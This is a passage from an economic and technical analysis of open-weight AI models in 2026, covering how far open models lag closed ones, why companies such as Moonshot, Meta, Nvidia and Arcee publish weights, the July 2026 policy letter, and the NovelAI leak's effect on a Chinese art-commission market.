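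The day after the launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said K3 had joined the top tier. Its main evidence was a ranking of front-end coding by the evaluation company Arena, in which K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot itself said that K3 trailed both models overall. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests in Moonshot's announcement and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.

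Some of those wins are doubtful. K3 scored 42 to Fable 5's 35 on a test of very long coding tasks, but Moonshot notes that Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. Moonshot also chose the tests, and scaling01 points out that they include no serious mathematics and nothing on cyber skills, biology or chemistry.

The lag gives a better idea of the distance than a count of wins. Most estimates look backwards: they take the best open model on a given date, find when closed models first reached that level and count the months in between. This requires a single scale for models that have taken different tests. Epoch AI builds one by assuming that a model of capability C gets the expected score

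score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a test of difficulty D, where a describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together.

Epoch AI found that the best open model lagged the best closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it measured the time since the best closed model was last not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient because Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

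An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure covers a shorter period, so the difference does not establish that the lag was growing in 2026.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. It estimated that the model was eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber skills, and The Decoder reports its results in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

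| What was measured | Model or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| General index, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 with the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI's index, applied by scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Artificial Analysis index, applied by scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Nine public tests | Before K3 | 4–6 |
| Eight private tests | Before K3 | 8–10 |
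| General measure, CAISI | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | 8 |
| Cyber skills, AISI | 2026 | 4–7 |
| Cyber skills, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 |

### Why the measures differ

K3's ranking depended heavily on the choice of tests. On the index of the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, it scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which were seven and five weeks old. On Epoch AI's index, according to scaling01's early calculation, it scored between two OpenAI models that were more than four months old. K3 is good at short coding problems and at agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps using software tools, and these make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

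The time open models take to catch up with closed ones differs most between public and private tests. Developers can see the questions in a public test and can train for them, on purpose or because the questions end up in their data. One can measure the lag from when a closed model first passes a given score to when an open model does, usually with scores set five percentage points apart. For scores that OpenAI's o1-preview passed first and DeepSeek's R1 passed next, the lag was 4.3 months. Across 17 tests and about 110 such lags, open models took roughly twice as long to catch up on the private tests as on the public ones.

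Some of that difference may have other causes. People who run private tests often send the questions to an outside host so that the developer never sees them, and hosts sometimes run open models badly. Closed developers have also had some access to two of the private tests, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI. But Epoch AI acknowledges the same weakness in its own work and thinks its four-month estimate is probably too low. The private tests deserve more weight in predicting how an open model will do on unfamiliar work.

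*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, a closed developer finds a new approach and moves ahead. The gap closes as others work out how it was done. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the firm treats as the start of the agent era. The firm concludes that catching up takes half as long each time.

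The cycles are easier to accept than the halving, which rests on three eras and depends on the starting model chosen for each. If the agent era starts with GPT-5.2, a closed model of about the same age that scored higher on the firm's own tests, the lag grows from 4.8 months to six. The measure also covers only the time until an open model matches the first model of an era, and by then the leaders have released better ones. Cloutier and colleagues report that K3 scores above Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

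SemiAnalysis has since published a test of professional tasks in fields such as finance and law. According to CafeF, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12% of the tasks, compared with 5.4% for DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and 2.7% for GLM-5.3. All three scores are low, but the differences between them are larger than a lag of a few months might suggest.

Cyber skills have received special attention because safeguards on an open model are easy to remove. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems before attackers get the same abilities without restrictions. It found that the lag had shrunk from 6–10 months at the start of 2025 to 4–7 months. The Decoder reported that a separate study by Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months. Epoch AI's later estimate of 6–7 months, based on GLM-5.3, is at the top of AISI's range, but the two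 used different tests, so the difference is not evidence of a trend. CAISI's cyber estimate for K3 is uncertain because it is based on a single set of 41 tasks.

### Models that closed developers hold back

All these lags are measured between release dates, so they leave out the time a finished model spends inside the company. Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview, a stronger relative of Fable 5, from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it in April for a limited programme and released Fable 5 to the public in June. Cloutier and colleagues count about 114 days between the probable end of Mythos's training and Fable 5's release. If closed developers typically wait four months and open ones wait one, a five-month lag between releases means that the open developer finished training eight months after the closed one.

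This delay between training and release was longer in at least one earlier case. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Older estimates of the lag were therefore also too short, so the trend in the lag may be more reliable than its estimated length.

An unreleased model also hides how far ahead the leader is. This affects estimates of how long open models will need to match today's best closed model, but not K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 had not come close to Mythos Preview's level. By extending past trends, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot or Z.ai would match Mythos Preview about 7 to 12 months after its April announcement. That is about twice K3's backward-looking lag on the same index, though the forecast is less certain than the measured lag.

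The lag could also grow because AI now helps the leading companies with their research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the change. Anthropic kept most of the strongest evidence out of the published version, so outsiders can check little of this.

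A backward-looking lag would be slow to show such a change, even though the difference in ability would start growing immediately. If the leader is four months ahead and doubles its pace while the followers keep theirs, the measured lag stays at four months for the first four months, because the followers are still reaching levels of ability that the leader reached at its old pace. The lag then grows by half a month every month, reaching eight months a year after the leader speeds up.

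AI assistance may speed up the followers too. Late in K3's development, Moonshot used an early version of the model for most of its work optimising the low-level code that runs on its chips. Any laboratory with enough hardware can now use K3 the same way. AI assistance probably helps the leaders more, because they still have better models and far more computing power to test new ideas. Nobody has measured how much more.

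### What has come out since K3

Moonshot has already replaced K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October and released as open weights on 4 November. The new model is the same size, and Moonshot made it by training K3 further, according to China Daily. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) adds that the model can run on Huawei's chips, so customers do not need Nvidia hardware. The new licence keeps K3's condition for large hosting companies and requires very large products to display the model's name, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

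The results again vary with the test. In Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests practical work on a computer, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On ProgramBench, another coding test, K3.1 Pro scored 31.5, compared with 65 for Opus 5.5. Arena ranks agents using more than 17,500 real sessions instead of set questions. K3.1 Pro is first among open models and thirteenth overall in that ranking, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

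Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's cybersecurity skills. It removed cybersecurity material from parts of the training because it did not want to publish weights with cyber abilities beyond the best that already existed. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, while a version without these precautions scored 90.5%. Part of any future lag in cyber skills may therefore be a choice, which makes it harder to use that lag to measure what open developers can build.

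Other open releases in the autumn were much smaller. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active, and reports that it ranks first or second among open models on most agent and coding tests. The comparison evidently leaves out K3, since it puts GLM-5.2 first on a test where K3 scores higher. The model beat one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on a test of tool use but was well behind on advanced science. Baidu published a base model with 280 billion weights on 5 November, and the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. A developer without Moonshot's money can still publish a useful model, and far more organisations have the hardware to run it than to run K3.

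### Why Chinese companies give their weights away

Moonshot did not have enough chips to serve everyone who wanted K3. It stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of the launch (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Kyle Chan of Brookings told Krywko that publishing the weights makes use of computing power other companies have already bought. Those companies can serve customers that Moonshot's own data centres could not, and the K3 licence lets Moonshot ask the larger hosts for a share of the income.

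American export controls have limited Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022. Chan thinks this makes open release more attractive but does not fully explain it. A younger and poorer company can also gain influence if developers abroad get used to its model. Foreign companies and governments unwilling to send data to a Chinese company can still use K3 by running it on their own systems. Rivalry within China also encourages open release, as it did when Baidu followed DeepSeek.

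Moonshot keeps some of the income from a new model. It was the only seller of K3 for 11 days and of K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing their weights, and it still sells subscriptions and access through its own service.

These motives have little to do with low training costs. A company with too few chips to serve its customers would have the same reason to publish a $300 million model as a $5 million one, provided that investors or hosting fees covered the cost. K3 therefore weakens the idea that open release depends on small budgets. Low costs may still have contributed, because Moonshot might not have got so close to the frontier without cheap methods, and investors might not have backed it if its earlier models had been worse.

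The Chinese state encourages openness, at least in public. Krywko reports that President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI at a conference in Shanghai in July. State-owned China Mobile invested in Moonshot's May funding round, but a private company's investment arm led the round, and there is little public evidence that the government paid for K3 directly.

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but would leave foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, and promises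 a simpler licensing process for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that its aims included preventing misuse.

The exemption protects K3 because its weights are already public. It does not protect unreleased models. If the final list covers the strongest models, developers would still need a licence to release new ones openly, even if the process is simpler, and officials could delay or refuse a release that a developer wanted and could afford to make. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance while the government finishes the list. Moonshot and Baidu both published new weights within three weeks of the draft, so the interim rules have not stopped open releases so far.

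## Why Meta, Nvidia and Arcee release model weights

Moonshot publishes its weights partly because it has too few chips to serve all its customers, but American developers release or withhold weights for other reasons. Meta has changed its policy on releasing weights several times since 2023. Nvidia funds free models because they help it sell chips. Arcee AI, a start-up with about 30 employees, published the weights of a large model because it doubted that anyone would pay for a closed one.

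### When a free model pays for itself

The best-known way to profit from a free product is to sell its complement, a product that people buy more of when the price of the other falls. Free models create demand for chips, hosting and customisation. Releasing a free model can also help a developer take customers from a rival that sells a similar one, attract researchers who want other people to use their work, and meet companies that later pay it for hosting or advice.

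Let S be the profit a developer would make by selling access to a closed model, G the gain from publishing the weights (including any hosting it still sells), and K the cost of making the model. The developer nets S − K if it keeps the model closed and G − K if it publishes the weights. Because K is the same either way, a profit-seeking developer publishes when G is larger than S. K only determines whether it makes the model at all, which it does when the larger of S and G exceeds K.

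Suppose the cost of training a model, K, falls from $8 million to $5 million. A developer that would gain S = $2 million from selling the model and G = $6 million from publishing it would not have trained one before, but now trains one and gives it away. If S is $6 million and G is $2 million, the same fall produces another closed model. Cheaper training therefore leads directly to open models only among developers that already gain more from publishing than from selling. It may also have an indirect effect, because it brings in competitors, which reduces S.

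A company that is unsure about releasing a model's weights has a reason to wait, because it can publish them later but cannot take them back.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta meant the first LLaMA only for approved researchers, but it leaked in early 2023. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to use. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out the business case a year later in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Llama 3.1-405B. He wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did not undercut its income. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, the way its phone apps depended on Apple's. He expected Meta to save money if the industry adopted its designs, as it had after publishing its data-centre hardware designs. In the terms above, Meta had a small S and a large G.

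The retreat began with Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta published two of the models and previewed a third, Behemoth, which was meant to teach the others, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*. Critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to the tests used to judge it. Meta postponed Behemoth and reorganised its AI laboratories. It also spent $14.3 billion on 49% of the data company Scale AI and offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as *Life After Llama* recounts. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced.

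Meta launched the new team's first model, Muse Spark (code-named Avocado), in April 2026 without releasing its weights. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) mentions a plan to release an open version. Four months after the launch, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse Spark.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed |
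| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | About 5 August | Closed at launch |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open, 30 billion weights, permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open, 816 billion weights, limits on large hosts |
| Muse Wonder | By October | Closed |

Muse Spark Open is version 1.2 with extra safety training, and the stronger Muse Wonder models remain available only through Meta's service, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model. In Meta's own results, it scored 76.4 on a coding test, compared with 85 for Kimi K3, but did better than K3 at choosing and using software tools.

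According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), the model uses 42 billion weights per token and can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per weight, it takes up 816 gigabytes, which is too much for one of these computers.

The licence for Meta's Muse Spark Open resembles Moonshot's for K3. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a company must sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model if its group earns more than $20 million a year. Llama 2's licence required an agreement only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Meta now appears to want a share of the hosting income it used to let others keep.

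### Does training cost explain Meta's decisions?

Training cost explains these changes poorly. Meta released Llama 4's weights even though the venture fund Innovation Endeavors estimated that the model cost more than $300 million to train, according to Forbes Hrvatska's *Najbolji otvoreni AI modeli dolaze iz Kine. Ovaj startup želi to promijeniti*. Meta kept Muse Spark closed, although it needed less than a tenth of the computation to match Llama 4 Maverick, one of the two published models, according to daily.dev's summary of Meta's announcement. Muse Spark may still have been expensive overall, because Meta probably used much of the saving to train a better model. But if efficient training encouraged openness, Meta should have been more willing to release Muse Spark than Llama 4.

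The sums are also small for Meta. It planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, mostly on AI infrastructure, and $300 million is less than half a percent of that.

Meta's competitive position fits the timing of its decisions better. It withheld Muse Spark's weights when it finally had a model close enough to the frontier to sell, and began testing paid access with selected users. The version whose weights it later published was no longer its best. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Muse Spark 1.1 still trailed the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one measure of coding, which suggests that Meta gave up few sales by publishing the weights.

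Analysts and Meta's critics disagree about what Meta gains from releasing weights. In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, Patience (2026) sees the release as a way to distribute Meta's AI on hardware that Meta does not control, since Glimmer runs on a laptop. In *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI*, a Thurrott writer suspects that Meta's strategy was failing and that it turned to openness to stay relevant.

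Zuckerberg gave political reasons in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published with Glimmer. He argued for spreading advanced AI widely, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026), and for American leadership in open models. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that he also complained that American restrictions helped foreign laboratories. All these motives could be real at once, and none of them depends on a fall in training costs.

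### Nvidia gives away models and sells chips

Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years, or $5.2 billion a year, on open-weight models that others can download free. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* cites a filing with the US financial regulator for the figure, and Nvidia executives confirmed the plan to *Wired*. If Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of chip sales after production costs, which is roughly its recent margin, it would recover this spending with an extra $7 billion of sales a year. By comparison, OpenAI alone committed to about $50 billion of computation for 2026.

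Nvidia benefits from open models partly because they spread demand for chips among many smaller customers, who have less power to bargain over prices. Closed developers buy chips too, but the largest can afford to design their own, as Google and Amazon do. A bank or hospital that runs an open model has to buy or rent chips designed by another company.

Another reason for Nvidia to release its own models is that other developers' free models do not have to run on its chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro runs on Huawei's, and Meta adapted Muse Spark Open to chips from Apple and AMD. If the best free models are optimised for other hardware, Nvidia may gain little from their popularity. Nvidia designs its Nemotron models for its own chips, and The Decoder sees them as a way to keep developers using Nvidia's products, especially if Chinese developers switch to Huawei.

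Nvidia's executives give milder reasons. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads its applied deep learning research, says a diverse and strong ecosystem is in the company's interest. Kari Briski, who is responsible for its generative AI software, says training the models also tests Nvidia's data-centre systems and helps it plan new ones. Nvidia would get that benefit even if nobody downloaded the models.

Nvidia's heavy spending has not yet put it in the lead. Nemotron 3 Super, released alongside the plan, narrowly beat OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on the Artificial Analysis index but scored below a Qwen model of similar size.

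Nvidia also invests in other companies that release weights. It has large stakes in Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab, Mint reports. It put about $800 million into Reflection's $2 billion round in October 2025, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Leads $2 Billion Round for Reflection AI*. Some of this money comes back to Nvidia because these start-ups train their models on its chips.

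Thinking Machines also published the full weights of its model, Inkling, and sells a complement to it, a customisation service called Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is concentrating on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on tests.

### Arcee's $20 million

Arcee is the best example of cheap training leading to an open model. It started in 2023 by adapting other developers' free models for large companies. Its founder, Mark McQuade, told AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, that this business ran into trouble when Meta began to pull back. The best free models were increasingly Chinese, and many of Arcee's American customers would not use them. In July 2025, Arcee decided to train its own.

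Arcee's Trinity Large has 400 billion weights and uses 13 billion of them per token. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that it was trained on 17 trillion tokens of text. More than 8 trillion of these were synthetic, meaning that software wrote or rewrote them. Pre-training took 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips.

Arcee put the cost at $20 million, which covers six months of computing, salaries, data and storage across four models. At an assumed $3 to $5 per chip-hour, the 1.6 million chip-hours used in the 33-day run would cost $5 million to $8 million, or about 25–40% of the total. The $20 million figure is much more useful to a newcomer than DeepSeek's $5.6 million because it includes most of what a newcomer would have to pay for.

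It was still a huge bet. McQuade said Arcee had committed 65–70% of its capital, while The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* puts the share at about half. These percentages seem to be based on different totals, since published figures for Arcee's fundraising range from $30 million to $50 million. By either estimate, Arcee could not have paid for the project if it had cost three times as much.

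Newer chips helped Arcee train its model faster. Its technology chief, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that training would have taken two to three months on the previous generation, and that better models would have appeared by then. But the chips were so new that much of the software did not support them properly. By the usual estimate, each chip averaged about 2.3 × 10^14 operations a second, a third less than DeepSeek got from its H800s, which have a much lower peak speed.

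Arcee also saved work by using methods and software that others had published. It took its training code from an open project, TorchTitan, and chose a training method, Muon, partly because Moonshot had used it for Kimi K2. For routing tokens to experts, it began with DeepSeek's method, which raises or lowers each expert's score by a fixed step. In Arcee's early runs, however, the routing became unstable after about a trillion tokens. The team suspected that fixed steps kept overshooting the right value. It replaced them with

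change = 0.0005 × tanh(2v), where v = (average load − expert's load) ÷ average load.

Tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so an expert with twice the average load gets nearly the full step down, while one with a load 5% above average gets only a tenth of it. Arcee also averaged each change with earlier ones. The run was stable afterwards, but the team made five other changes at the same time, so it's unclear how much this one helped.

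Arcee had little to lose by releasing its weights. Atkins said that nobody would use a closed model from Arcee unless it was the best or the cheapest of its kind, and called open source "an unbelievable marketing tactic". The company had tried requiring larger businesses to buy a licence for an earlier model, but found that this did not suit a business that makes its money from customisation. It released Trinity Large under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In the terms used earlier, S was close to zero, G was modest, and K had fallen far enough for Arcee to afford it.

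But Meta's retreat also created an opportunity for Arcee, according to McQuade, so Arcee might never have trained Trinity if Meta had kept releasing strong models. That fits the earlier argument that a good free model discourages others from training their own.

The finished model was useful, but it came close to the frontier on only some tasks. The reasoning version scored 91.9 on an agent test where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.3, but on graduate-level science questions it scored 76.3% and Opus scored 89.2%.

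Joe Floyd, an early backer of Arcee, said in an article carried by Mint that several investors had refused to fund the company because its success might hurt their stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic. Arcee nevertheless raised new money in September at a valuation above $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). Forbes Hrvatska had earlier reported that Arcee was seeking more than $200 million to build a model with over a trillion weights. That is ten times the cost of the Trinity project, which suggests that a developer can enter the field on a small budget but may need far more money to stay in it.

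### Reflection, Olmo and Apertus

Reflection AI has the same aim as Arcee and far more money. Two former DeepMind researchers founded it in 2024, and it has raised about $4.6 billion, according to FutureSearch (2026). On 16 October 2026 it published the weights of its first large model, Beam. FutureSearch ranks Beam tenth among open models on the Artificial Analysis index, with a score of 30 compared with the leader's 46.

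Beam did not cost billions of dollars to train. Under30CEO (2026) reports that the model uses 23 billion weights per token and learned from 23.8 trillion tokens, which implies almost the same pre-training computation as DeepSeek's V3. Its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produced R1, probably cost more. It took four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $21 million at $3 an hour. DeepSeek reported using only 147,000 chip-hours to develop R1 from V3, including the experimental R1-Zero. If other developers spend as heavily on reinforcement learning as Reflection did, cheaper pre-training will lower the total cost of a good model much less than it used to.

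Even so, these runs account for a small part of Reflection's spending. It rents computing power from SpaceX for roughly $150 million a month, partly to prepare a larger model. It plans to earn the money back by selling services to companies and governments, so it keeps its training data and full training process private. FutureSearch's median forecast for Reflection's revenue at the end of 2027 is only $60 million a year.

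Public and charitable funders have different aims. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the data and code for its Olmo models as well as the weights, which makes them open-source in the strict sense. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia pledged $152 million to this work, about half each. Lambert, who worked on Olmo, said in his interview with Arcee that a version with one billion weights takes 11 days to train on 128 H100s. That is about 34,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $100,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

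Switzerland's Apertus is also open-source. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on a public machine and released it in September 2025. The table compares the largest models of these four developers. Its cost estimates cover only pre-training and assume V3's training speed and rental rate, so they can be compared with one another but are not what the developers paid.

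| Model | Weights used per token | Training text (tokens) | Estimated pre-training cost | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | $1.9 million | Charity and public grants |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | $2.2 million | Investors, $20 million project |
| Beam | 23 billion | 23.8 trillion | $5.4 million | Investors, $4.6 billion raised |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | $10.3 million | Swiss public institutions |

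The pre-training estimates differ by a factor of about five, while Reflection has raised 230 times what Arcee spent on its project. A low training cost may be necessary for Arcee and convenient for a university, but it is a poor predictor of how much an open developer will raise or spend.

Ai2 and the Swiss universities never aimed to sell access, so S hardly affects their decision. Their funders want models that scientists can study and that a country can use without depending on a foreign company. Lower costs let these funders do more with a fixed grant, and the price of training probably mattered for BLOOM in much the same way.

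### Developers that could publish and don't

Even the companies that train most efficiently keep some models closed, so low cost alone does not lead a company to publish everything. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but sold Qwen3-Max, its flagship of September 2025, only as a service. It owns a large cloud business, so free models can bring in customers who then pay for hosting and for the stronger closed model. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Chinese companies in general had started to return to closed models.

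OpenAI makes a similar division. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under the Apache 2.0 licence. State of AI puts their reasoning close to that of o4-mini, a small model that OpenAI was then selling. OpenAI could have afforded to give away more, so its budget does not explain why it kept its best models closed.

Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI now all sell their best model and give away a weaker one. They lose few sales this way, because customers who will pay for the best model are unlikely to settle for the free one. Under this arrangement, cheaper training can lead to more and better open models every year while the best models stay closed.

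### The July 2026 letter on open weights

The launch of Kimi K3 made these business decisions a political issue. The US government then considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, a group of 25 companies and organisations published a joint letter opposing restrictions. The first signatories, listed in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Arcee, Reflection and Hugging Face. The later list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 200 names, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

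The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers control their own data. They concede that nobody can recall a released model and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that they would miss in a closed one. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, to invest in shared data and tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept targeted legal measures against unlawful copying.

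Many signatories sell products that are used with open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel make chips, Amazon and Microsoft rent them out, and dozens of the smaller companies build software on models that others have trained. A ban on Chinese weights would raise the price of something these companies use or help sell. Signing did not commit anyone to publish a model, which may be why OpenAI and Google could sign while keeping their best models closed.

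Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a company post, writing that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them or prevent the Chinese government from training a secret model for its army.

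He disagreed with the letter about safety. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. He proposed tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

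Critics saw a commercial motive. The Next Web quotes one who said that open weights compete with Anthropic's economic strategy. That is true, but OpenAI and Google also depend on selling closed models and they signed, so this motive alone cannot explain why Anthropic did not. The Next Web also notes that Amodei has argued for years that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Anthropic has a financial interest in two of his proposals, since limits on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors.

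In August, the White House moved toward the signatories' position by exempting American open-weight models from security reviews before release, according to FutureSearch. Amodei had asked for the same tests whether or not a developer publishes its weights. If closed models still need a review and open ones don't, American developers have another reason to publish their weights, unrelated to the cost of training.

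## A leaked image model and the market for commissioned anime art in China

Unlike Meta and Arcee, NovelAI did not choose when its weights became public. The American company Anlatan runs NovelAI, a subscription service that began with story-writing and added an anime image generator on 3 October 2022. Anlatan had built the generator by modifying Stable Diffusion, which was free, and kept its own version closed. On 6 October hackers broke into its servers and published the model and its training code. Anyone with a suitable computer could then make the kind of pictures that NovelAI charged subscribers $10 to $25 a month to make.

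The theft is useful for research because neither artists nor their customers could prepare for it. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) used it in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* to study Mihuashi, the leading Chinese site for commissioned art. Their study is the closest available test of how free weights affect a creative market. It cannot show whether cheap training makes developers release models, because Anlatan never meant to release this one.

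Before the leak, few people in China could use an image generator. Zhang and colleagues report that China had no provider of its own, and that language, payment and government restrictions kept people from using foreign ones. Searches for AI painting on Baidu rose sharply only after the leak, when the model and instructions for running it spread on Chinese social media. Anlatan could not get the files back. GitHub (2022) published a notice of 30 November in which the company asked the site to remove a project that linked to the stolen model, posted by a user the company had caught once before, along with 23 copies of the project.

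### Character drawings against wallpapers

A buyer on Mihuashi posts an order with a category, a description and a price range, such as 50 to 200 yuan (about $7 to $29). Artists apply, and the buyer picks one and pays when the work is finished. The site keeps 5%. Zhang and colleagues collected 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023.

Demand for art also changes for reasons unrelated to the leak, such as the start of a school term, so comparing orders before and after it would not be enough. Difference-in-differences accounts for these other changes by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. The affected group here is the *tachie*, a full-body drawing of a standing character, which is the kind of picture NovelAI's model made. The comparison group is wallpapers, because the researchers thought the model was unlikely to produce elaborate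 ones. If tachie orders had doubled while wallpaper orders rose by 20%, the estimated effect of the leak would be a 67% increase in tachie orders (2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67).

The study makes the comparison with a regression:

log y = α + δ + β × (treated × after) + ε

Here y is a category's average price, number of orders or revenue in one week. The term α covers lasting differences between the two categories, δ covers anything that affected both in that week, and ε is what remains unexplained. "Treated × after" equals 1 for tachie orders after the leak and 0 otherwise, so β measures the effect of the leak.

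The result is valid only if the two categories would have moved in parallel without the leak. The study's graph shows that they did before the leak, which is encouraging, but nobody can observe whether they would have continued to do so.

### Correcting the percentages

The study reports that the leak lowered the average price by 64%, raised the number of orders by 121% and raised revenue by 56%. These figures cannot all be ordinary percentage changes. Revenue is average price times the number of orders, so the first two figures would imply that revenue fell by about 20% (0.36 × 2.21 ≈ 0.80).

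The discrepancy arises because the paper presents coefficients on logarithms as percentages. The regression tables give these coefficients as −0.643 for average price, 1.21 for orders and 0.567 for revenue. They add up correctly (−0.643 + 1.21 = 0.567) because revenue is price times orders, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The percentage change for a coefficient β is e^β − 1, which is close to β when β is small (−0.1 becomes −9.5%) but far from it when β is large. The average price fell by 47%, orders rose by 235% and revenue rose by 76%.

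The table applies the same conversion to the study's other results, all measured against wallpaper orders.

| Tachie orders | Average price | Number of orders | Revenue |
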